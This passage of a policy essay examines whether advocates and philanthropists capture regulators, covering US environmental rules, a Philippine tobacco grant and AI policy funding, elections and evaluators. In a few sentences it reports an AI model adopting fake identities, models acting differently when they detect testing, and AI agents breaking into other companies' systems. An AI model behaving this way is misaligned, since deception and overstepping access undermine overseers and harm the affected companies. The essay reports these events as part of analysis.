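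Other emails suggest that NRDC had limited control. The EPA had promised final rules by May 2012, but it delayed them as the presidential election approached and finished more than three years late. In its reply, *Carbon Copy*, NRDC describes the history as "NRDC threatens to sue, and EPA fails to settle". After the EPA proposed the plan in 2014, NRDC pressed for improvements, arguing that falling clean energy prices would let states meet the proposed targets and save a net $1.8–4.3 billion.

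On this evidence, NRDC's influence on the design of the rule passes the third test. It wanted a particular approach, worked for years to spread it, and plausibly caused the EPA to choose it. The case that NRDC caused the decision to regulate at all is weaker, because Obama had campaigned on climate change and the 2010 settlement came from a lawsuit that the Bush administration had already lost.

The Supreme Court gave critics their best argument on the other two tests. In February 2016, it suspended the plan before the plan took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled 6–3 that Congress had not authorised the EPA to base limits on moving electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. NRDC's proposal had relied on similar flexibility, and a lawyer quoted by The New York Times in 2014 had warned that this made the plan easier to attack in court. If we measure the public interest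 by the statute as the courts read it, the plan departed from the public interest in the direction NRDC wanted.

The EPA's cost-benefit analysis is evidence against capture. The agency expected the plan to bring benefits of $34–54 billion a year by 2030, at a cost of $8.4 billion. A rule can be good for the public and still exceed an agency's powers. Even if exceeding those powers counted as acting against the public interest, one rule that never took effect wouldn't be the repeated redirection that Carpenter and Moss's definition requires.

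### The mercury rule

CEI's second example is the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards of 2012, which limit mercury, other toxic metals and acid gases from power plants. CEI says the rule was a top priority for NRDC and threatened to close 17% of the country's coal-fired plants. According to CEI, the rule was meant to protect a supposed group of pregnant women who eat more than 200 pounds of fish that they catch themselves in the most polluted inland waters.

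CEI's cost figure of $10 billion a year is close to the EPA's own estimate of $9.6 billion. The two sides differ about the benefits:

| Benefits counted | Value per year | Compared with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mercury reductions that the EPA could express in dollars | $4–6 million | Less than a thousandth |
| All benefits the EPA could express in dollars, mostly from less fine-particle pollution | $37–90 billion | About four to nine times as much |

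The equipment that removes toxic pollutants also reduces fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. The larger total includes this benefit and is the better guide to public welfare, as long as the EPA doesn't count the same reduction again for another rule. Critics object that the EPA regulates particles under other parts of the law and shouldn't use them to justify a mercury rule, but preventing a fatal heart attack is a benefit whichever pollutant the rule targets. The smaller total is also incomplete, because the EPA could put a dollar value on only a few of mercury's effects.

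In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate power plants' toxic emissions. The justices did not decide whether the rule was worth its cost, and the limits stayed in force while the EPA reconsidered.

Later administrations had several chances to abolish the limits. In February 2026, the Trump administration repealed amendments that the Biden administration had added in 2024. The amendments had tightened the limit on particles, required continuous monitoring and set a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal (Hart-Curran, 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). But the administration kept the 2012 rule, which the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "highly effective". By 2021, mercury emissions from coal plants were 90% below their level before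 the rule.

Even an administration very friendly to coal kept the rule CEI had chosen as its example. That is some evidence in the rule's favor, but it doesn't prove the rule was worth $9.6 billion a year. Many coal plants closed because natural gas was cheap, and those closures also reduced emissions. Plants that stayed open had already bought the equipment, so repeal in 2026 would have saved much less than repeal in 2012.

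Both parties have changed how they count benefits when it suited them. By 2019, the EPA had forecast that its planned replacement of a climate rule would cause up to 1,400 additional premature deaths a year. Friedman reported in *E.P.A. Plans to Get Thousands of Deaths Off the Books* (2019) that officials intended to adopt a new calculation method that would greatly reduce the forecast. In the 2026 fact sheet, the EPA criticised the Biden administration for not putting a dollar value on the toxic pollution its amendments would prevent. Applying the first test honestly would mean choosing a method before anyone knew the results.

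The mercury rule fails the second test under the full count of benefits, because the public gained from it. It passes under the narrow count, but CEI would then need to show that NRDC caused the change, and CEI offers little evidence of that beyond NRDC's enthusiasm.

### Sue and settle

Advocates may also have influenced the mercury rule through lawsuits. The Clean Air Act sets deadlines for the EPA to issue or review many rules, and lets anyone sue if the agency misses one. The EPA often has no defence in these "deadline suits", so it negotiates a new date. Critics call this "sue and settle". They say agencies welcome lawsuits from friendly groups and then privately commit to rules those groups want.

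The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, published the best-known count in 2013. It found 71 lawsuits that federal agencies had settled in this way between 2009 and 2012, and attributed more than 100 new rules to them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a much smaller number. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014) found that nine of the 32 major rules the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013 followed settlements of deadline suits, of which there were seven. The mercury rule was one of the nine.

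The counts differ mostly because the Chamber included smaller rules and other agencies, while GAO counted only major EPA rules, usually those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. GAO relied on the EPA to identify which rules had followed settlements, because no public database links the two. It also left out lawsuits that challenge existing rules, including the one that led to the 2010 carbon settlement, so we can't use its total to determine how NRDC gained its influence over the Clean Power Plan.

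GAO also read the seven settlements, and none specified the content of a rule. Two set a schedule for issuing rules, and five let the EPA decide that a rule was unnecessary. The agency still had to publish a draft and invite comments before finishing any rule. A 1986 Justice Department policy generally forbids settlements that commit an agency to something the law leaves to its discretion. Officials could recall only one exception for the EPA, a 2008 agreement to conduct two studies related to water quality.

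The public could also comment on the settlements, but it made little difference. The EPA received between one and 19 comments on each of six drafts and none on the seventh, and it didn't withdraw from any of the seven settlements.

Critics have a better case about the EPA's priorities. Yeatman (2014), who worked for CEI, argues that Congress has given the EPA far more deadlines than it can meet. National environmental groups file nearly all the lawsuits over missed deadlines, so in his view they decide what the agency does first. GAO calls the effect on priorities limited. Officials told it that the suits change the timing and order of rules but not which rules the EPA issues.

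However, the order in which an agency does its work matters a great deal when the backlog is long. The EPA has to review its standards for toxic air pollution every eight years. By October 2014, it had finished 28 of these reviews, 27 of them after lawsuits, and another 57 were overdue. Most of the staff available for reviews were working through 27 standards listed in a single 2011 settlement. If an agency can finish ten reviews a year, 57 will take nearly six years, and whoever sets the order decides which standards wait that long.

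Those figures also show that the deadlines had little effect without lawsuits. The EPA signed the seven settlements between ten months and more than 23 years after the deadlines Congress had set. If the statute defines the public interest, the groups were moving the agency back toward the public interest. To meet the second test, a critic would have to identify more valuable work that the EPA postponed, and Yeatman's general point about scarce staff doesn't do that.

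Other evidence for a takeover is thin. One witness told a Senate hearing in 2015 that there was "no record to substantiate claims" that settlements let private groups take over agencies, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate panel probes 'sue-and-settle' tactics' impacts on policymaking*. Trade and industry groups file 50% more lawsuits against the EPA than conservation groups do, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *GAO Senate Testimony, Report Debunk Republican Criticism of Environmental Lawsuits* (2015). The centre is itself a frequent plaintiff. Its figure covers all kinds of lawsuit, so it doesn't contradict Yeatman's claim about deadline suits.

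Twelve states sued the EPA over sue-and-settle agreements in 2013, but a federal judge quickly dismissed the case, High Country News reports. Elections had more effect than the lawsuit. Scott Pruitt, who had joined the suit as Oklahoma's attorney general, became head of the EPA in 2017 and issued a directive against the agreements. President Biden's EPA head revoked it in 2022.

### Tobacco grants to the Philippine drug regulator

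Critics found no payment from advocates to the regulator in the American cases, but the Philippine Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for one. In 2016, the FDA had a new tobacco programme and too little money to hire staff for it. It applied to several international bodies, and The Union, an anti-tobacco and lung health organisation based in Paris, agreed to help. The money came from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the billionaire and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

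The grant was worth $150,430, and the Philippine government was to add about $336,000. The Philippine House Committee on Good Government and Public Accountability described the terms in a 2021 draft report. The FDA could spend the money only on an agreed plan of tobacco control work, and the donor could inspect its documents. The FDA spent about 3.5 million pesos (roughly $70,000) on temporary staff. It spent some of the rest on laboratory chemicals and computer systems, and returned 1.6 million pesos. The temporary staff studied other countries' rules while the FDA was preparing its own regulations on e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which it issued in December 2020.

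At a public hearing that October, FDA officials admitted receiving the money when members of Congress asked about it, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Solons file resolution to probe FDA's acceptance of foreign funds* (2020). Two of the members called for an inquiry, during which Representative Rodante Marcoleta said the arrangement might be regulatory capture. He pointed out that e-cigarette companies had to register with the FDA and pay for independent studies costing millions of pesos, but cigarette companies didn't.

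The FDA's director, Rolando Enrique Domingo, replied that the law allowed the agency to accept grants, that auditors had found nothing wrong and that the donor had set no policy conditions. The Union sold nothing that the FDA regulated. Permanent employees supervised the temporary staff and helped write the final policy. A Civil Service Commission official told the committee that the grant broke no law, but would have if the donor had interfered directly in policy.

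The committee accepted that the FDA could legally take grants but found this one improper, because the donor's "avowed policy is to ban or restrict" the products in question. It also criticised the FDA for not disclosing the grant until someone asked, and said officials might be liable for breaking ethics and anti-corruption laws. The committee doubted that researchers paid by an anti-tobacco group could be impartial, but it didn't identify any error in their work or any clause the donor had dictated.

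There is good evidence that the donor didn't get everything it might have wanted. Lawmakers objected that the foreign funders favoured banning e-cigarettes in countries like the Philippines. Local anti-tobacco groups also asked for a total ban, which the FDA rejected as inconsistent with the law. Congress had already told the FDA, in a 2020 statute, to regulate these products, and the Philippines had ratified a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco control. The rules therefore followed both, at least in outline.

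The charge fails the second test as the committee presented it. Marcoleta's comparison with cigarettes could have led to a stronger argument that strict rules on e-cigarettes might have damaged public health if they kept smokers from switching to something less harmful. That argument would have required an estimate of how many smokers were affected, but the committee spent much more time on the grant and the welfare of tobacco farmers. On the third test, the donor clearly intended to strengthen tobacco control, and its money paid for research behind the rules, but nobody showed that the FDA would have written different rules without the money.

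The people making the accusation also had an interest in the outcome. One of the inquiry's sponsors, Deogracias Victor Savellano, told the committee he had a duty to protect the tobacco farmers he represented. Valderama (2022), in *Emasculating the FDA*, reports that some of the lawmakers had gone on sponsored trips to tobacco companies' facilities in Europe. The Union paid for the project that produced her article, so she isn't a neutral source either.

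The committee didn't object to outside money in general. It urged the government to review a 2010 rule that restricts officials' dealings with the tobacco industry, and said agencies should be able to accept the industry's donations, with some limits on communication. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, told the news organisation PCIJ that if the grant had promoted smoking, "they would not be complaining".

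Congress then took most of the authority over e-cigarettes away from the FDA. In May 2021, while the inquiry was under way, the House approved a bill to move e-cigarette regulation to the trade department. Domingo resigned in January 2022. The bill became law that July and also lowered the minimum age to buy e-cigarettes from 21 to 18.

### Privately paid lawyers in state governments

Bloomberg's foundation also paid for legal staff in American state governments. In 2017, it gave $6 million to launch the State Energy & Environmental Impact Center at New York University, according to E&E News' *State AGs rebuked for 'soliciting billionaires' in climate cases*. The centre recruits experienced lawyers and pays their salaries while they work for state attorneys general, the officials who represent a state in court and enforce many of its laws. The Washington Times (2018) reported salaries of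 $75,000 to $149,483 a year for a two-year commitment. Ten offices were taking part by December 2017, according to the centre's *Three More Attorneys General Selected to Boost Legal Work* (2017).

An attorney general has to apply for a lawyer and show a commitment to the centre's subjects. The centre describes its help as non-partisan, but in *State Attorneys General Playing Unmatched Role Advocating for Environmental Values* it says it supports those "advancing progressive legal and policy positions" on energy and the environment. The Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the centre that he knew of no Republican office that had received one of its lawyers. He called the programme a way for Bloomberg to "skirt legislative bodies", and complained that executives from clean energy companies sat on the centre's advisory council. If so, they could be bootleggers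 in Yandle's sense, since lawsuits against fossil fuel companies could help their businesses.

The chairman said the lawyers had submitted comments supporting stricter drinking water rules, helped lead lawsuits against petrochemical companies and worked on a Connecticut case against a natural gas company. The Washington Times (2019) reported that a centre-funded lawyer in New Mexico wrote the attorney general's official analysis of a bill requiring carbon-free electricity by 2045. The attorney general's spokesman replied that the state alone supervised its lawyers, and the governor signed the bill.

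None of these examples shows that the money changed a decision. Seventeen attorneys general joined some of the actions on the chairman's list, and a state that applies for an environmental lawyer presumably already wants to bring environmental cases. A researcher could compare the number of such cases an office brought before and after it received a lawyer, and compare that change with the change at similar offices that didn't receive one. Even a large increase wouldn't establish harm, because the extra cases might enforce laws that states had neglected for lack of staff.

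The more serious concern is fairness to the people these lawyers prosecute. A prosecutor can decide in private whom to investigate, whereas a regulator who takes a research grant still has to publish a rule and hear objections. A defendant may reasonably wonder whether the donor's cause affected the prosecutor's choice. The donor also influences an office's priorities by paying only for environmental work, much as deadline suits influence the EPA's.

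A court in Wisconsin is considering this objection. In 2024, the state's attorney general, Josh Kaul, hired a centre-funded lawyer to prosecute breaches of environmental rules, and dairy groups sued (WPR, *Farm groups sue Wisconsin Attorney General Josh Kaul*). According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of their complaint, they allege that his agreement with NYU required the state to use the lawyer to further the centre's own goals. If the contract says that, it is much better evidence of outside control than the salary alone. In August 2025, a judge rejected Kaul's request to dismiss the case (Clark, 2025, *Wisconsin lawsuit over AG's use of outside environmental lawyer advances*). The ruling established that the groups could sue but did not decide whether their claims were right.

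### How the cases compare

| Case | Money to the regulator | What advocates probably changed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan | None found | The design of the rule | The Supreme Court suspended it and later rejected its legal basis |
| Mercury rule | None alleged | At most the timing | The Supreme Court told the EPA to consider cost, and later administrations kept the limits |
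| Deadline suits | None alleged | The timing and order of rules | One administration restricted settlements and the next lifted the restriction |
| Philippine FDA | $150,430 | The amount of research the FDA could do | Congress moved most e-cigarette regulation to another department |
| State attorneys general | Lawyers' salaries | The amount of environmental work an office could do | A lawsuit in Wisconsin went ahead |

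Advocates had the most influence where they gave the regulator no money. NRDC shaped the Clean Power Plan by producing a detailed proposal before the EPA had one and persuading people the agency would later consult. The Philippine grant and the lawyers' salaries look worse, but critics have yet to identify a decision that would have gone the other way without either. A ban on private money for regulators would have stopped the grant and the salaries but not NRDC's work.

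Courts were good at limiting agencies but didn't examine capture. The justices who rejected the Clean Power Plan's legal basis considered what Congress had authorised, and they could have reached the same result if the EPA's own staff had devised the plan. Courts would also have upheld a rule that advocates had written in full, if it fell within the agency's powers and the agency had followed the proper steps. A court's decision to uphold or strike down a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether advocates had captured the agency.

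Disclosure came late in the cases where it mattered most. The public learned about NRDC's role from journalists and Senate investigators, and about the Philippine grant because a few legislators asked. Neither the EPA nor the Philippine FDA would have lost much by disclosing at the start who had contributed what. Companies that opposed the rules could then have challenged the proposal or the research on its merits during the comment period.

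Elected politicians reversed more than anyone else, but they often moved policy toward the regulated industry, which has its own reasons to want a weaker regulator. In the Philippines, the industry's allies used a complaint about $150,430 to help take e-cigarettes away from the health regulator, the FDA. They could have taken the simpler step of seeking a bigger budget for the agency. Ana Rivera, an FDA director, had told the committee that the agency would be very grateful for more money from Congress, and the committee recommended a review of the FDA's funding.

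## What philanthropic money has done in AI policymaking

The US Congress, like the Philippine FDA, has had too few staff who understand a new technology, and private donors have offered to pay for such staff. Philanthropists have also funded think tank research on AI and the organisations that test AI models. The three tests for capture require this kind of access, a decision that the money changed, and a loss to the public. Critics often treat the access alone as proof.

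### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. The programme began at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which first advertised placements of 6 or 12 months starting in 2022 and listed 15 people in the first class. The foundation set aside nearly $3 million for that class, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

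By October 2023, Horizon had more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two of the committees that handle AI bills.

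The programme has grown since. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, with placements lasting up to two years. Both headcounts are running totals, so fewer fellows work in government at any one time.

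The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows. Federal criminal law bars executive-branch staff from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. That law doesn't cover congressional staff, and it doesn't apply to a foundation's interest in a cause because that interest isn't financial.

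Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the rules should be stricter and that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, had advertised "drafting legislation" as part of the job. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

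Stretton's rule would be hard to apply evenly. It would keep a fellow paid by a cancer charity away from cancer research bills, which may be the only subject the office needs her for. Disclosure would be much less disruptive and would let a senator give her advice less weight.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices, but he didn't say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, a programme document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that candidates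 with a range of ideologies were welcome and that no particular worldview was required.

The fellows' influence is most likely to be found in Blumenthal's licensing plan, but his office wouldn't say whether its fellow had worked on it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing, which she thought would entrench the few companies able to comply. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden those same companies and spare start-ups. Congress never passed the plan, so neither prediction could be tested. The plan also had other supporters, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had urged Congress to license AI companies.

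Congress passed no AI licensing law even with the fellowships, so federal law on AI would almost certainly be the same without them. It is much harder to say how the drafts, hearings and briefings would have differed. Some offices would probably have found other fellows, and others would probably have relied more on company lobbyists. A researcher could learn more by comparing bills from offices that received a fellow with bills from offices that asked for one but didn't get it.

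### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. RAND, where Wei and colleagues did their study of industry capture, helped write the order.

Politico reported RAND's role that December, relying on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary by Best of AI. In a 2024 letter, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the report's main claim that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. RAND's spokesman described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico's source, as quoted by the partisan site Liberty Nation, objected that RAND had been the "initial recommender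 for key provisions" when it should have been helping officials with their own priorities.

In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all $26 million granted that year at his discretion. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's earlier work when it gave a further $2.5 million, and it later added $6 million for RAND's technology policy centre.

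A funder that leaves the spending to the recipient can still choose one whose views it already knows, even though it isn't buying a particular recommendation. Matheny was well known among effective altruists, and according to Cruz he also sat on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

Cruz found that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had given a Senate subcommittee. Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting was probably well advanced. He may therefore have been recommending what he knew the White House already planned. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting. Matheny and Alstott had also worked in the Biden White House, so their contacts there did not depend on grants.

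RAND's people didn't get everything they asked for, either. In April 2023, Alstott emailed a plan to license advanced AI, but the order required reports and no licences. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it wasn't final.

Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without Open Philanthropy's money, since his White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023. Without the money, the reporting requirement might have been weaker or missing. That is plausible, but confirming it would take the drafts and emails. Senate investigators had such emails for NRDC and the Clean Power Plan. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and supply documents.

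Cruz is less convincing about the harm. He called the order a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies, and wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the companies' "charitable arm". Requiring companies to report safety tests doesn't censor anyone, and the requirement applied to the few that could afford the largest models. Cruz would have had a better case if he had argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supplies that Biden used to demand the reports. If it did, the order departed from the statute's purpose much as the Clean Power Plan did.

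No court ruled on that question before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months. An April 2024 RAND paper that Cruz quotes had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider permanent laws. Congress didn't pass any, so any influence RAND had over the order ended when Trump revoked it.

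### Staffing the safety institutes

In November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Taxpayers paid for both, but philanthropists had helped indirectly by spending years funding the small field from which the institutes could recruit.

In April 2024, the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. He had advised Open Philanthropy and founded the research group from which METR grew. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers close to effective altruism already "largely dominate" Britain's effort to regulate advanced AI, but did not count them. Kwak's identity channel refers to shared backgrounds like these. To show that these backgrounds affected the institutes' work, a critic would need to know who else applied and which tests other people would have chosen.

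Both governments later changed the institutes' names and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

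Ministers redirected both bodies simply by announcing the change, which would have been difficult if a movement had controlled them. The testing continued. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions a report in which the British institute described an Anthropic model that took on "multiple fake identities", a finding that an institute run for Anthropic's benefit would have had reason to withhold.

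The British and American governments would probably still have created testing bodies without philanthropic money, because they were competing to lead on AI. But the institutes would have had fewer independent specialists to choose from and might have hired more people from AI companies. We can't know how that would have changed their findings. The governments gave neither institute the power to make binding rules or stop a company from releasing a model, so there was little regulation for anyone to capture.

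### Spending on the 2026 elections

Supporters of AI safety rules outspent the industry's super PACs in the 2026 elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses campaign filings up to 6 November to put their super PACs' spending at $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million from super PACs that favour light regulation. Curi's earlier figure of $48 million also counts individual donors. Gage describes four main networks:

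| Network | Main backers or leaders | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman of OpenAI | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and teaching unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
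| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Little of this money is philanthropy in the usual sense, because American law bars charitable foundations from backing candidates. Much of it came from people in the AI industry, and one of the largest contributors was Anthropic, a company that the proposed rules would constrain. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction has a limited effect, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

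The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Including other groups, spending passed $29 million (WYSU 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so neither side can have changed the district's position on AI very much.

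After that, the industry's network mostly avoided close races. The most it spent on one was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina's Senate race. The network finished with more than $20 million unspent. Curi reports that Greg Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

These results don't show that the safety groups' money worked. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats. Public First backed candidates from both parties, which allows a rough comparison. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, so party probably mattered much more than Public First's support.

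Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center for AI Safety in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although the Center had good reason to claim credit. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption and the cost of living. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but someone who opposes a nearby data centre doesn't necessarily have a view on how the government should test AI models.

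It is fairly certain that Democrats would still have won Congress if nobody had spent money on safety candidates, though a few primaries might have gone differently and more candidates might have kept quiet about AI, as some of the donors had feared. The industry's position had certainly weakened by October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network spent $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Their newsletter, Transformer, has philanthropic backing and favours regulation, but the spending is on the public record. They attribute the change mainly to AI accidents and voters' reaction to them.

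#### Why winning an election isn't capturing an agency

When a group captures an agency, officials make decisions for it that the public neither sees nor approves. A group that backs a candidate still has to persuade voters, who can hear the other side and vote the winner out later. The winner also has only one of 535 votes in Congress. Super PACs have to report their donors, although nonprofits such as Public First Action can keep most of theirs secret.

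Elections don't rule out capture, because Carpenter and Moss's definition covers legislatures as well as agencies. Voters who chose a candidate because of food prices haven't approved her views on AI, and she may feel indebted to whoever paid for her advertisements. If the winners of 2026 repeatedly wrote laws that suited their donors and hurt the public, the spending would be the first step in a case for capture. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its members haven't decided anything yet.

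Either side can also use campaign money as a threat. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", meaning that candidates who accept it should expect attacks. Donors to safety candidates complained that the industry was making the same kind of threat.

### Outside evaluators

Several AI companies now say they will let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic promised this first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

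The evaluators have good technical reasons for wanting this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, when it may already have done damage inside the company. They also couldn't see how the company supervised its models, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo, which also offers a monitoring product, adds that it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. So it is recommending a service it hopes to provide, though the service may still be worth having.

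A legal requirement would turn that hope into steady income. Suppose Congress required six companies to admit evaluators at a cost of $15 million each per year. The $90 million would pay for 300 people at $300,000 each, including overheads. A nonprofit couldn't distribute the money to owners, but it could raise salaries, hire more people and depend less on donors. Its staff would then have a material interest in preserving the law, much like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. METR currently takes no money from the leading AI companies, so its material interest in such a law depends on whether it would accept payment under one.

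*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would affect nonprofit evaluators' interests differently. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would leave less work for nonprofits and might take away some of their staff. A nonprofit evaluator that campaigned for the SAFE AI Act would be putting safety ahead of its own income. One that supported outside inspection but opposed government inspectors would need to explain why.

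Evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, since a company can refuse to invite them back. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to protect their independence. It says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

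Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "crank claims", thinks this isn't enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a small circle of people who move between evaluators, AI companies and charities. One evaluator's chief executive had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropy that funds AI safety. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman examines the forum's detailed standard and finds that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

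An evaluator could respond to both pressures by lobbying for more inspections and then making each one lenient. The public would pay for the inspections and get little protection. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the companies, so that no company could drop an evaluator for writing a harsh report.

So far, this is only a risk of capture, because no federal law requires the inspections. Some outside checking would probably have followed the break-ins of 2026 even without philanthropy. The White House, whose officials had been attacking effective altruists, gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Philanthropy has had a clearer effect on who can do the work, because donors built up several of the specialist groups. Without these groups, the companies might have turned to accounting firms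 or defence contractors, and it is uncertain whether those would have been more independent or less competent.

### What advocates have failed to win

By December 2026, the United States still had no binding federal law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Proposals for licensing had failed in 2023, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage.

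The movement has gone years without winning a major federal statute, which would be strange if it had captured Congress. It also failed to control Anthropic, its closest corporate ally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's draft bill could have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

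Advocates may have had influence even where no law passed. In June, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, a large move toward what safety groups wanted. Hashim and colleagues also say the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would formalise what the Trump administration already does.

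Events explain the strongest AI bills better than philanthropic money does. Open Philanthropy had been paying for AI policy staff since 2022, but those bills appeared only after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release for the SAFE AI Act, Representative Sara Jacobs gives those incidents as a reason for acting. Politicians rarely credit lobbyists, so her explanation is weak evidence by itself, but the timing supports it. The money may still have mattered, because funded groups had people and proposals ready when Congress became interested. There is still no federal law, and that would probably be true without the money too, but the bills might have come later or been less detailed.

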